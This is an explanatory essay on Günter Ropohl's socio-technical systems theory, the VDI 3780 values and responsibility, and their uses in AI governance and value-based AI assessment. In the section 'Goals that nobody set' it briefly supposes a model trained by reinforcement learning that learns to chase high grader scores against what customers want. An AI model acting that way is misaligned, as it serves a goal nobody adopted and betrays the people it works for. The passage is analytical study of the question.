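# Günter Ropohl's systems theory and technology assessment in AI governance

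## Ropohl's socio-technical system, value octagon and model of responsibility

Günter Ropohl (1939–2017) was a German engineer and philosopher of technology. He studied mechanical engineering and philosophy in Stuttgart and held a chair in Frankfurt from 1981 to 2004. His central claim is that nobody can understand a machine apart from the people who make and use it, because people and machines form a single acting unit, the socio-technical system.

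AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Writers on the subject draw on three things connected with Ropohl: his systems model, the eight values in VDI 3780 (a guideline by which German engineers assess technology), and an account of responsibility that covers companies and public bodies as well as individual engineers. Much of this belongs to technology assessment (TA), the systematic study of a technology's conditions, consequences and alternatives, which experts carry out to inform decisions about it.

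### The systems model

Ropohl (2011) gives the fullest account of the model in *Allgemeine Technologie* ("General Technology"), the electronic edition of a book first published in 1979. Ropohl (1999) gives a short English version in *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*. He thought engineers tend to ignore the social side of their work and social scientists know little about machines, so he turned to systems theory for one language that could describe both the social and the technical.

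The language starts from a purely formal object: a set of elements and a set of relations among them. Ropohl reads this object in two ways. Seen from outside, a thing has attributes (its inputs, outputs and internal states) and functions that connect them. Seen from inside, it has parts, and relations that connect the parts. Putting the two readings together gives his definition of a system:

S = {A, F, K, P}

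A is the set of attributes, F the set of functions, K the set of parts and P the set of relations between the parts. Ropohl uses "function" in its mathematical sense, for a relation between inputs and outputs that implies no purpose. A car's gearbox, for example, has the function of converting one speed and torque into another. Whether this suits the driver depends on the driver's aims, which Ropohl models separately. The definition also yields a hierarchy, since any part may itself be a system and any system may be part of a larger one.

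Four laws hold for all such systems:

1. A system is more than the set of its elements, above all because the relations among them determine its character.
2. The structure of a system determines its function.
3. Different structures can produce the same function (the principle of equifunctionality).
4. No description confined to one level of the hierarchy is complete (the principle of excluded reductionism).

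A calculation in Ropohl's book illustrates the first law. Five parts allow twenty directed links between pairs. Each link may be present or absent, so the same five parts can form 2²⁰ (more than a million) different structures.

To get from this skeleton to technology, Ropohl adds a theory of action. An action system is anything that acts, and acting means turning a starting situation into a final one according to goals. He has real agents in mind, such as a person, a firm or a state, and he complains that sociological systems theory tends to speak of systems of actions and forget who performs them. By the fourth law, one level of agents will not do. The model therefore has three: the individual, the organisation and society. (The book adds a fourth, an emerging world society.)

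An action system has the same three subsystems at every level. The execution system does the physical work of transforming matter and energy. The information system coordinates this work by taking in, processing, storing and passing on information. The goal-setting system produces the goals and norms that guide the other two. In a conventional company, shop-floor workers make up the execution system, salaried staff in middle management make up the information system, and the directors set the goals. In a parliamentary democracy, the government, parliament and parties set goals; the civil service, courts, media and universities handle information; and businesses, the police and the army execute. Ropohl notes that the model does not justify any of these arrangements, and a firm whose members took turns at all three functions would fit it just as well.

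### What a machine can take over

The concept of equifunctionality brings machines into the analysis. The analyst starts with one agent, real or imagined, who performs a whole action. The analyst then breaks the action down into partial functions, such as receiving information, processing it, supplying energy, guiding a tool and working on the material, and asks whether a technical object would deliver the same result for each.

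To judge whether a person and a machine perform equivalent functions, Ropohl extends Alan Turing's test from computers to technology in general. A person in one closed box and a machine in another receive the same input. If an observer can find no difference between the outputs, the two functions are equivalent. The designer may then assign the function to a person or a machine, according to what is feasible and desirable. The designer then reassembles the functions, some performed by people and some by machines, into a socio-technical system. Ropohl sees this as another form of the division of labour, like the division between trades or between the departments of a firm.

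Broadly, machines first took over handling material, then supplying energy, then processing information. There are exceptions, such as the foot-driven potter's wheel, which only guides the movement and leaves everything else to the potter.

Ropohl writes that human and technical subsystems can both perform a great many functions, "except for the goal-setting function of course". He gives no argument for this exception in the paper. In the book, he defines technical objects as lacking a goal-setting system, and later treats it as an assumption that humans ultimately set the goals, however much computers help to prepare the decision. The exception is therefore a premise of the model, and Ropohl never puts goal-setting to the two-box test that he applies to the other functions.

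Ropohl denies only that a machine produces goals of its own. Action systems can generate goals, but they can also accept them from outside as commands, and artefacts can embody goals that people have built into them. He illustrates the difference by comparing his computer with a colleague. If the computer fails to carry out a command, it is defective, whereas a colleague who fails to carry out a request has made a free decision and can give reasons for it.

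Ropohl uses the pocket calculator to show how an object can carry knowledge. Only particular people could once extract a square root. The makers of the calculator built that ability into a device, which made it available to anybody. Ropohl calls this technical institutionalisation, because it makes a pattern of behaviour general, much as a social institution does. The owner of the calculator can then obtain square roots without having learnt the method. This is technical socialisation, in which people acquire such patterns from artefacts as well as from one another, who used to be their main source.

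Artefacts may incorporate goals as well as abilities, and users are sometimes overwhelmed, in Ropohl's phrase, "by alien goals". He calls this whole condition alienation. It comes from sharing work with machines, whoever owns them, and he thinks that a better understanding of technology can relieve it but never abolish it. His book also describes the loss of practical skills. Pupils with calculators lose the ability to do rough mental arithmetic. A firm that hands its accounts to a computer and dismisses most of its bookkeepers has hardly anyone left who knows how to handle an unusual case or a computer error.

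### Computers and artificial intelligence

*Allgemeine Technologie* uses the computer as its opening case study, in a chapter that Ropohl wrote for the second edition (preface dated 1998) and lightly updated in 2009. He describes a computer in the dealer's storeroom as a dead thing. When someone uses it to write a text, he says, the person and the computer write it together as one working unit. That unit also includes other people, because their labour is already in the machine.

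Ropohl says that computers can think, with restrictions. They can replace people in mental tasks that someone can describe unambiguously, among which he includes chess. They also outperform people in such tasks by so much that the change becomes qualitative. For example, a weather forecast calculated by hand would be ready only after the weather had passed.

Ropohl reports a dispute about the restrictions. Some computer scientists expect machines to match every human intellectual performance and then develop abilities beyond human reach. Their opponents hold that self-reflection, self-criticism, creativity and the understanding of meaning are inseparable from persons, so no program could ever have them. Ropohl does not settle the dispute, and says only that people use computers for the time being and that nobody should wish for this relation to be reversed one day. This matters for the goal-setting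 exception because a reader could grant machines all the disputed abilities and still agree with Ropohl that people ought to set the goals. That agreement would then rest on a judgement about what is desirable, not on a limit of the technology.

Two asides in the chapter read differently today. Ropohl asks why software does not let users explain what they want informally, in open text, which chatbots now allow. He also wonders what a world society will look like in which people mainly let their computers communicate with one another.

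Ropohl had already discussed some of these topics in an essay on human and "artificial" intelligence in *Technologische Aufklärung* (1991). The essay deals with the intelligence-like performances of computers and the limits of technical information processing. It also treats information as a public good and discusses the democratisation of information technology, so it considers who controls the machines as well as what they can do.

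### VDI 3780 and the eight values

The Association of German Engineers (VDI) issued guideline 3780 in March 1991. The September 2000 edition, VDI's *Technikbewertung* (2000), is in German and English, and the German version is authoritative. The German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Technology assessment* (2000), and the publisher, DIN Media, both list this edition as current.

It is safer to describe the guideline as associated with Ropohl than as written by him, because it is hard to tell how much of it is his own work. Its title page lists a VDI committee on the foundations of technology assessment and no individual authors. In a preface of November 1978, Ropohl thanks the members of the VDI's technology assessment committee among the people who stimulated or influenced his thinking. The preface shows that he was in contact with the VDI's work more than twelve years before the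 guideline came out, but it acknowledges the committee's influence on him, not a contribution he made to its work. The guideline's section on values also appears in *Technik und Ethik*, a collection that he edited with the philosopher Hans Lenk.

The guideline centres on eight values, commonly drawn as an octagon. The table gives their English names from the VDI edition. The contents follow Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Begriffsbestimmungen aus dem Glossar der VDI-Richtlinie*, the Baden-Württemberg teacher-training service's lightly edited version of the guideline's definitions.

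| Value | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Usefulness, feasibility, effectiveness, reliability, precision, technical efficiency |
| Economy | Low costs, profit, and the survival and growth of the firm |
| Prosperity | Meeting needs, growth, international competitiveness, full employment, fair distribution |
| Safety | Freedom from bodily harm, the survival of individuals and of humanity, low risk |
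| Health | Physical and mental well-being, longer life, fewer burdens from work, products and production |
| Environmental quality | Protection of landscapes and species, sparing use of resources, low emissions and waste |
| Personality development | Freedom of action, information and opinion; creativity; privacy and control over one's own data |
| Societal quality | Participation, solidarity, cultural identity, order, transparency, justice |

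Projektlabor TU Berlin's *Anforderungen an Technologien*, which reproduces the list, distinguishes economy, which concerns the single firm, from prosperity, which concerns the economy as a whole. It also divides the risk that falls under safety into the risks of normal operation, failure and misuse. The scheme, which engineers drew up around 1990 for all kinds of technology, thus covers misuse, privacy and the survival of humanity.

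Under the definitions in the Lehrerfortbildung BW version, goals can relate to one another in four ways, and so can values. A general goal may contain more specific ones. Two goals may be indifferent to each other, so that pursuing one does not harm the other. They may compete, so that pursuing one impairs the other. Or one may serve as a means to the other. A second braking system in a vehicle, for example, serves safety but competes with economy. These relations can shift, since knowledge of the available means may change the goal. Every means also has unintended consequences, and whoever identifies them usually discovers further goals that they fulfil or frustrate, so the list of relevant goals tends to grow during an assessment.

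The guideline has a chapter on the types, phases and methods of assessment and another on the institutions that might carry it out. According to the Lehrerfortbildung BW notes, assessors first determine which values and goals bear on the case and how these relate, then weigh them against each other, and finally decide. The octagon helps with the first step, but it contains no rule for ranking the values and no moral argument for preferring one to another.

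### Who answers for technology

Somebody must answer for the result of weighing and deciding. Ropohl developed his account of responsibility in *Ethik und Technikbewertung* (1996) and in his contributions to *Technik und Ethik*. He divides the concept into the questions of who answers, for what, to whom, by what standard, when and how. A sentence such as "the engineer is responsible" leaves most of these questions open, so people who agree on it may still disagree about what she answers for, to whom and by what standard. It might mean that she answers to a court, by the standard of the law, for a faulty calculation after an accident, or that she answers to her own conscience, before the product exists, for uses that she can barely foresee.

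Ropohl's case against leaving responsibility with the single engineer is based on his systems model. Research, invention, manufacture, marketing and maintenance together make up what he calls the production system. Except in borderline cases like Robinson Crusoe, this system has to be an organisation rather than one person. The organisation depends on the wider society for its ideas, its economic goals and the rules it works under. In the book he observes that an industrial firm pursues goals that often have little to do with its workers' wishes, and that one can hardly credit its output to individuals, only to the firm as a whole.

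Ropohl makes that last remark about credit, to criticize rewarding people for individual performance, but the same reasoning applies to blame. An employed engineer contributes part of the product, knows part of its likely effects and, in most firms, has no say over the goals. Holding her alone responsible for the whole product would assign responsibility to someone without the necessary knowledge or power.

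The "who" must then include companies and public bodies that answer through fixed procedures, which is what institutional responsibility means. Individuals remain responsible too, because an organisation acts only through the people in it, and the principle of excluded reductionism rules out explaining everything by either society or persons alone. But including institutions changes the kind of remedy needed. Ropohl writes that technical development has so far gone on in a "more or less anarchic way", and he expects globalised capitalism to make this worse unless humanity learns to master its own history. The instruments he names, technology assessment and global policies for sustainable development, are both work for institutions.

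### The word "socio-technical" and three grades of borrowing

Ropohl's model rests on the term "socio-technical system", which he traces to labour studies at the Tavistock Institute in London at the end of the 1950s, citing a 1960 paper by Fred Emery and Eric Trist. Until then, researchers studying industrial work had mostly taken the machinery as given and asked how workers could adapt to it. The Tavistock researchers wanted to shape the technical and social conditions of work together, so that efficiency and humane conditions would no longer conflict. In 1979, Ropohl extended the idea from the factory to technology in general.

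Ropohl mentions that the organisation theorist Erwin Grochla adopted the idea of the socio-technical system soon after the Tavistock group, and he notes that the socio-technical work system has since become textbook knowledge in the study of work. A present-day author can therefore take the term from several sources other than Ropohl.

Writing on AI relates to Ropohl in one of three ways. Some works depend on his model for their argument, using his action systems, his division of functions between people and machines, or his questions about responsibility. Others only cite him, typically for a definition, and then argue on different grounds. A larger number resemble his work but show no link to it. An author who calls AI "socio-technical" and asks for institutional oversight without mentioning Ropohl may be right on both counts, but the similarity is not evidence of his influence.

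## What writers on AI take from the systems model and the account of responsibility

In *KI-basierte Arbeitssysteme in produzierenden Unternehmen* ("AI-based Work Systems in Manufacturing Companies"), von Garrel, Jahn and Lange (2026) use Ropohl's own procedure to answer how a manufacturer should divide work between people and AI. Their argument therefore depends on him. A reference to Ropohl is not enough to show such dependence, because a writer can take a definition from him and then argue on other grounds.

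### Machines that replace and machines that add

The chapter splits a whole job into functions, tests each one for equivalence, and assigns it to a person or a machine. It also reprints Ropohl's chart of the stages by which machines take over work. The chapter depends on Ropohl's model because it has no other procedure for dividing the work.

The chapter also distinguishes substitution, in which a machine takes over something a person used to do, from complementation, in which it contributes a function no person could perform. Software that copies figures from invoices substitutes for a clerk, while software that detects a failing bearing from thousands of vibration readings a second does something no fitter could do. The difference matters for oversight because, after a substitution, some people still remember how to do the job, at least for a while, and can judge the machine's work, whereas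 nobody can check a complementary function by doing it by hand.

Von Garrel and colleagues draw this distinction but make little use of it. Their main product is a table for describing any industrial AI system by sixteen features, including its learning method, its explainability, and its level of autonomy (six levels, from a person deciding unaided to a machine deciding alone). The table has no row for whether the machine replaces a human function or adds one, or for who sets the goals. The chapter describes Ropohl's execution and information systems but leaves out the goal-setting system, which he reserved for people. A firm could fill in all sixteen rows for a shift-planning system without recording who decided that it should minimise cost rather than, say, night work.

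The chapter also departs from Ropohl on generative AI. It concedes that such systems now extend to work once thought purely human, such as writing and design, but calls this synthetic reproduction from large amounts of data, not real substitution. Ropohl's two-box test rules out that reply because it compares outputs and ignores how each box produces them. Under this test, a machine has taken over the clerk's function if nobody can tell its report from the clerk's.

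In their account, the worker who remains becomes a kind of curator who evaluates the results and takes responsibility for them. This places responsibility on the last person in the process, whereas Ropohl's analysis of the firm traces it back to the people who chose the goals.

### Two citations that carry less weight

Chu (2021), in *A Decentralized Approach towards Responsible AI in Social Ecosystems*, cites Ropohl's 1999 paper three times. Two of the citations support a general approach of studying AI together with its users, providers and regulators, and pursuing technical and social goals jointly. Chu could have taken this approach from the Tavistock researchers, whom he credits with the term "sociotechnical", and his diagram of a sociotechnical system comes from organisation research. In the third citation, Chu borrows "technical institutionalisation", Ropohl's name for the way an artefact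 spreads a pattern of behaviour. Chu counts AI as an example and concludes that designers should make AI foster good institutions. This changes Ropohl's idea that an artefact such as the pocket calculator itself works like an institution, because Chu's institutions are organisations and forums in which people make rules.

On this basis Chu builds a simple model of machine learning in which users supply data and receive a service in return. One component learns from many users' data, and another applies what the first has learnt. Chu wants to give users real control over the exchange and to impose rules on the data, the trained model and the code. Both would run on a public infrastructure of digital identities that no single company or authority controls.

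A graduate, for example, could obtain a cryptographically signed diploma from her college and show it to a company that screens applicants with AI. The company could verify the diploma without contacting the college, and she could withhold details that might bias the screening. An auditor could issue a similar certificate to an AI provider, and customers could ask to see it before signing up. Chu argues that the provider should not control people's identities because anyone who wants to complain about a system needs an identity in another, independent system. The argument is sensible, though Chu offers only a sketch with informal examples, and it does not depend on Ropohl's work, which the paper cites.

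In his bachelor's thesis, *Vorstellung eines sozioinformatischen Analyseansatzes zur Technikfolgenabschätzung in Anlehnung an Vesters Sensitivitätsmodell* (2015), Krafft analyses the ride-hailing company Uber with a method devised by the biochemist Frederic Vester. He quotes Ropohl's passage about the person and the computer who write a text together as evidence of how inconsistently authors have used the term "socio-technical system" since the Tavistock studies. He then adopts Andrea Kienle and Gabriele Kunau's definition instead because, he says, they systematised the term for information technology.

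Their definition draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A social system consists of communications that refer meaningfully to one another. It becomes socio-technical when a technical system supports those communications, the two shape each other, and the social system includes the technology in its description of itself. Krafft's example is the chat service ICQ, whose users began to exchange ICQ numbers instead of telephone numbers.

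Krafft presents the choice as a matter of what suits the field, but it has a drawback he does not discuss. Ropohl built his systems out of agents and complained about theories that leave out who acts, whereas Kienle and Kunau build theirs out of communications. Their approach may be good for mapping how the parts of a platform fit together, but it is poor for finding out who should answer for the platform, because a communication cannot be taken to court or made to pay compensation.

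Krafft draws on Ropohl once more in the thesis, in a side argument against Vester's claim that nothing is less cybernetic than the way a computer calculates. Krafft replies that this holds only for the machine in isolation, citing Ropohl's view that person and machine form a unit. The main result, that only half of Vester's eight rules for viable systems apply to socio-technical systems, does not depend on Ropohl.

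### Three accounts of machine agency

Other writers reach similar conclusions without citing Ropohl. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) starts from a different tradition in the philosophy of technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (Schrape, 2025) and *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) draw on the sociology of technology. Kropp and Renner study a therapeutic device for children.

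| | What belongs to the system | Can a machine be an agent? | Who answers for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudina and van de Poel | Technologies, people and social rules; with AI, also artificial agents and the technical rules between them | Yes, but without intentions; people remain the moral agents | People, under laws and rights of appeal; no fixed division among them |
| Schrape | People and technology acting together, in the economic and political setting that shapes both | In principle, at every level of agency | Depending on the case, whoever the AI assists, the company at the centre of a network, or a fund |
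| Kropp and Renner | Patient, family, therapists, device, data, costs and legal rules | Only jointly with people | The people and organisations in the network, together |

Kudina and van de Poel give the example of a government agency that uses an algorithm to search for welfare fraud. The fairness of the search depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether officials may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. They use "institution" to mean rules of this kind, not organisations. Their analysis therefore shows which rules are missing, but Ropohl's emphasis on organisations is more helpful to a falsely accused family that needs to know which body to take to court.

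Schrape distinguishes five levels of agency: changing something, choosing between given options, generating new options, acting intentionally, and carrying experience over from one area of life to another. His example of the last is John Boyd Dunlop, a veterinarian who had worked with rubber for years before he developed the air-filled bicycle tyre. In March 2025 Schrape judged public AI systems to be weak at the top two levels. That judgement quickly became dated, but the scheme can accommodate the change because it doesn't exclude machines from any level, whereas Ropohl's model excludes them from one function in advance.

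Kropp and Renner describe a composite case. Noah, a small boy, learns to wash his hands during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the habit grows into a compulsion. Years later his family is offered a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate and alerts him when his stress rises. By then his washing is automatic, and the wristband prompts him to stop and think. One therefore cannot simply assign purposes to the human and automatic behaviour to the device. Kropp and Renner use the term "co-agency" for what the boy, the wristband and the therapists do together.

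An analyst using Ropohl's model could record that the wristband has taken over the function of noticing stress. A plain list of functions would not show that this division of labour is meant to be temporary, since the therapy succeeds when Noah no longer needs the device. On responsibility, the paper is closer to Ropohl than its vocabulary suggests. It says that people authorise the introduction of AI and that "none of those actors is AI itself". It treats the organisation's decision to bring the system in as decisive.

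### Goals that nobody set

One objection to Ropohl's single exception, that machines cannot set goals, is that training might give an AI system a goal that nobody set. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. A company might train a model this way to help its customers, but the model might instead learn to seek high scores, even where the customers want something else.

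Nobody at the company wanted such a model. Ropohl could answer that people build goals into artefacts and that people built the grader, but they would not have meant to build in the goal that emerged. Ropohl allows for goals that an agent generates and goals that it accepts from others, and a by-product of training fits neither description well.

A model that follows goals people did not choose would refute Ropohl if his exception is a prediction that no machine will ever do so. It would not refute him if the exception is a definition. He defines technical objects as lacking a goal-setting system, so a model with goals of its own would no longer count as a technical object. The definition would then be of little use to engineers, who would learn that they had misclassified the model but not what to do next.

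His two-box test suggests a better reading, in which the exception concerns whose goals count. If a board of directors in one box and an AI system in the other were given the same briefing, and nobody could tell their company goals apart, the two functions would be equivalent by Ropohl's standard. But equivalence does not settle who should perform a function, because the designer still has to ask what is desirable. One can therefore accept that a machine is able to set goals and still hold that its goals bind nobody until people have adopted them.

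This reading also withstands an argument from the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, on whom Schrape draws. They point out that people take most of their intentions from shared cultural patterns, and they see no reason why such patterns could not also exist in technical form. Their argument is a problem for the view that people should set goals because only people originate them, but it does not affect the claim about authority.

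On this reading, the exception would still hold for the model that pleases its grader, but a goal that nobody had adopted would be steering the system. Anyone who applies Ropohl's model to AI would therefore have to record any goals that training has produced as well as those the directors have chosen, and compare the two. Ropohl's comparison of his computer with a colleague, who can give reasons for refusing a request, is little help here, because a chatbot can also give reasons and the listener still does not know whether they caused its response.

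### Systems that change in use

Ropohl's analysis assigns each function to a person or a machine, but AI systems may change too quickly to map this way. Noah's wristband, for example, might start with fixed thresholds and later adjust them to his data. Kudina and van de Poel observe that older socio-technical systems also learnt, but only through the people in them. With AI, a technical part learns too, so they add artificial agents to their list of parts.

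As a point about the formal definition, the objection fails. Ropohl counts internal states among a system's attributes, and a function can link the present input and state to an output and a new state:

(output, new state) = F(input, present state)

The parameters a model adjusts as it learns can serve as its state. Its behaviour then changes over time while F remains the same. If engineers replace the learning method itself, the analyst can widen the boundary to include them.

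The objection has more force in practice. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, note that some of the largest neural networks have billions of connections. They consider it very hard, if not impossible, to fully understand how such a network behaves, and even harder to predict what it will learn. An analyst can describe F in general terms and still be unable to say what the system will do next year. A finding that a machine and a person perform equivalent functions then holds only for the system as it was when tested. Any division of labour based on such findings, including the one von Garrel and colleagues propose, would need retesting whenever the system has learnt something new.

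Germany's standards bodies have faced a version of this problem. DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), to which more than 570 experts contributed, makes six central recommendations. One is to develop specifications for assessing medical systems that continue to learn. Another is to treat people as part of the system in all phases of the AI life cycle. This idea fits Ropohl's work and that of the Tavistock researchers equally well, and the wording does not show where it came from.

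The human side of the system can also change without any change in the software. Noah's family might learn from the wristband which situations upset him and start to avoid them. His therapists would regard this as a setback, because avoiding them reinforces his anxiety. Kropp and Renner therefore ask for continuous validation of the data processing, models and calibrations. They also want therapists to remain able to judge a patient's progress with and without the sensor data.

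Krafft faces the same difficulty in his analysis. A socio-technical system's self-description normally changes all the time, but he deliberately holds it fixed so that he can sort influences into internal and external ones. Every systems analysis needs such a snapshot, but problems arise when people keep using an old one. Krafft also recalls David Collingridge's dilemma, in which people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive. Repeated testing helps only if somebody has both the duty and the power to act on the results.

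### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who can justly be held responsible. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can to some degree foresee and control. The maker of a learning machine cannot foresee everything it will learn, and the operator cannot control each thing it does.

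Fritz and colleagues show how wide the gap can look. They follow a machine-learning system from the first algorithm to the person it affects and list eight candidates for responsibility, most of them with an excuse. The system is an artefact, and its users have to work with something they do not understand. The managers and data scientists do not decide individual cases. The people who supplied the training data often did so unknowingly, and the software engineers could not foresee what the system would do after it had learnt. The other two candidates are the algorithm developers and the organisation that uses the system, and the paper gives no excuse for the organisation.

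Ropohl's questions about responsibility (who answers, for what, to whom, by what standard, when and how) show that Matthias's argument works best when an individual answers for a particular outcome, after the event, by the standard of personal fault. Other combinations of answers narrow the responsibility gap. For example, a hospital can answer for its decision to use a system, for monitoring it, and for failing to withdraw it in time. It can do so even if it did not foresee a particular output, because it knew, or should have known, that some outputs would be unforeseeable.

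Part of the gap remains, because an organisation can take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm. Schrape reports a proposal by the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner that a fund or insurance scheme should compensate victims when the harm comes from a network of AI systems whose decisions nobody can trace to a single party. This would not find anyone at fault, so it will not satisfy people who think serious harm calls for blame.

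The philosopher Luciano Floridi would fill the gap by treating AI systems themselves as accountable, though not responsible, and would have people modify, disconnect or delete a harmful one. Deleting a system may prevent further injuries but does not help anyone it has already injured. Fritz and colleagues reject this extension of moral agency to machines and reserve the concept for humans. Their restriction also makes it slightly awkward to hold institutions responsible, since a hospital is not a human being either. Ropohl would reply that organisations act only through their members, so the hospital's responsibility adds to theirs and does not replace it.

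Little work applies this scheme directly to AI. Von Garrel and colleagues and Chu cite Ropohl's work on systems but do not use his account of responsibility. Kropp and Renner come closer. They draw on Matthias Maring and Hans Lenk, Ropohl's co-editor, for the idea that responsibility is a relation in which a person or organisation answers for an action or its consequences, with regard to a protected good such as health, according to some standard. They do not specify these elements for their own case, and they say that they offer no definitive answer on how to organise responsibility.

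The omission matters because, as they themselves point out, therapists, technicians and families in a network may each assume that somebody else will take responsibility. To remedy this, they propose seven guidelines, which range from keeping designs revisable to precaution and human-centred design. Most of these set out what ought to happen without assigning the job to anyone, so everybody can agree that the wristband's calibration needs continuous checking and still leave it to somebody else.

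Ropohl's questions would require a more definite answer. The clinic might answer to Noah and his parents for the decision to use the wristband, judged by whether his treatment is working, at fixed dates and after every software update. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer might answer to a regulator for false alarms and data handling. The therapist might answer for noticing whether Noah has come to depend on it. With duties divided this way, the parties could no longer excuse themselves by saying responsibility was shared, but they could still dispute the boundaries. If an update changes the threshold at which the wristband alerts him, the clinic and the manufacturer may each expect the other to have tested it. Ropohl's questions show that this must be settled in advance, but somebody still has to decide who does the testing.

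## The VDI 3780 values and value-based assessment of AI

No published study appears to have applied VDI 3780 or its octagon to a particular AI system, although the guideline's eight values look like ready-made criteria for testing one, since they already include privacy, transparency and justice. Hartmann comes fairly close with a concept for the socio-technical assessment of AI at work, but he bases it on theories of action and control and on long-established procedures for evaluating work systems.

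The closest German counterpart is the VCIO model from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). The VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. By then, organisations had published well over a hundred guidelines on AI ethics. Nearly all named similar values, but they left developers unsure how to apply those values.

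### From a value to an observation

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern, such as transparency, and a criterion defines when a system fulfils it. Since people can rarely observe directly whether a criterion is met, the model adds indicators, which are questions, and observables, which are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

One criterion for transparency, for example, is that the developer discloses where the data came from. One of its indicators is whether anyone has documented the data's origin. The best answer is a comprehensive log of all training and operating data, with version control. A log kept by an intermediary, such as the data supplier, ranks lower, and no log ranks last.

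Nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. The AI Ethics Impact Group illustrates this with a lake. People who drink the water want little phosphate in it, while people who fish there want more because it supports the fish's food supply. Both value water quality and accept the same phosphate reading, but they disagree about whether the reading is good. The Impact Group concludes that people have to argue about values at all four levels.

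That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the group's other aim, a consumer label modelled on the one for energy efficiency. The label would show a letter from A to G for each of six values, but someone would have to settle the disagreement between the drinkers and the fishers before anyone could assign the letters.

### How the grades add up

The group considered two ways of combining many observables into one letter grade. The first averages them, as schools do with marks, so a good result makes up for a bad one. The second sets minimum requirements, so a bad result on one indicator lowers the grade however good the others are. The group recommended the second because it regards the indicators as necessary conditions. For example, a company that checks for bias and then ignores what it finds is no better than one that never checked. However, once the weakest indicator has fixed the grade,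 a company gains little by improving the others.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, with experts from companies including Siemens, SAP and BASF. They chose averages. An A counts as 0, a B as 1, and so on down to G, which counts as 6. The score of a criterion with n indicators is

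criterion score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, rounded to the nearest whole number

An A (0) and a B (1) average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, a B. Some indicators, called anchors, override the average. A G on a negative anchor gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a positive anchor gives it an A. One positive anchor for privacy is about anonymity, and a data set that demonstrably contains no personal data earns an A on it.

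The grade for the value is then the mean of its criteria's grades, and there are no anchors at this level. If a value has three criteria with grades G, A and A, the mean is 6/3 = 2, a C. A value can therefore receive a fairly respectable grade on the label despite a complete failure on one criterion.

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand take up this problem in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025). They add principles to the model, which tell people how to act, whereas values describe states worth having. They keep only three values (well-being, justice and understanding) and reclassify transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability as principles. They try the scheme on two cases with invented ratings.

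The first case is a robot that searches a danger zone for radioactive sources and people. In their scenario, it has a 50% chance of detecting a person of colour and a 95% chance of detecting anyone else. If the grades were averaged, good grades elsewhere could make up for this failure. They argue that it should instead lower the grade for justice as a whole, because detection may decide whether somebody lives. The second case is an entertainment program that swaps faces in photographs and works less well when the skin tones differ. They think it might be reasonable to let this failure count only towards the average, provided users can see the low rating.

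They also suggest that a D could count as failure where much is at stake. In another example, the robot's makers have only partly defined its security measures. On the same evidence, its grade for well-being is B if the failure counts only towards the averages above its own criterion, and D if it carries all the way up.

Martin and colleagues are right about the robot, but their remedy would make the label less useful for comparing products, which was its main purpose. If assessors choose the anchors separately for each use, a B for one product no longer means the same as a B for another.

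### The risk matrix

A system's grade does not depend on how the system is used. Software that predicts whether convicts will reoffend gets the same label whether it informs a parole hearing or helps plan support after release. The AI Ethics Impact Group adds a matrix by the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig that classifies the use, to decide how good the grade has to be.

One axis is the intensity of potential harm, which covers effects on fundamental rights, the number of people affected, and damage to society as a whole. The other is how much people depend on the decision. They depend on it less if a human stands between the machine and the outcome, if they can switch to another system or avoid the decision altogether, and if they can challenge the result. The same recommendation algorithm scores low on both axes when it selects advertisements for clothes and high on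 both when it controls access to medicines.

The group refuses to measure harm by multiplying damage by probability. That, it argues, would equate leaving the house without an umbrella before a storm with the risk of a nuclear accident. The matrix gives five classes:

| Class | What the group recommends |
|---|---|
| 0 | No rating |
| 1 | An interface for testing the system from outside, and an explanation of its role in the decision |
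| 2 | Disclosure of the input data, and quality figures that the authorities can recalculate |
| 3 | Only decisions that people can understand, with the data and learning method open to scrutiny |
| 4 | No AI system at all, as with autonomous weapons |

A regulator could then require, for instance, that class 2 systems score at least a B on every value. The group expects most systems to fall into class 0. It leaves regulators to set the boundaries between the classes, so applying the matrix still requires their judgement.

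### Resemblance to the octagon

None of the three VCIO documents lists VDI 3780 or Ropohl in its references. The 2020 report names a paper by the philosopher Christoph Hubig as the model's foundation. Hubig, a member of the group, also headed a VDI commission on the ethical principles of engineers, and the report calls the procedure "consistent with the VDI's approach". Krafft had quoted Ropohl in his thesis on Uber. These personal links do not show that anyone derived the model from the octagon.

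VDI 3780 and VCIO are also somewhat alike in method. According to the guideline's definitions, as Lehrerfortbildung BW reproduces them, people can obtain criteria for judging technology only by reference to values, and should quantify those criteria where possible. VCIO develops this idea much further, but it is general enough that two groups of engineers and philosophers could have reached it separately.

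The lists of values overlap only in part. The table matches them by content, since the same concern often has a different name.

| Octagon | Six values of 2020 | Five values of VDE SPEC 90012 |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Reliability | Reliability |
| Economy | None | None |
| Prosperity | None, though justice touches on fair distribution | None |
| Safety | Reliability | Reliability |
| Health | None, apart from the working conditions of data labellers | None, apart from the working conditions of data labellers |
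| Environmental quality | Environmental sustainability | A criterion under fairness |
| Personality development | Privacy | Privacy |
| Societal quality | Justice, transparency | Fairness, transparency |
| None | Accountability | Accountability |

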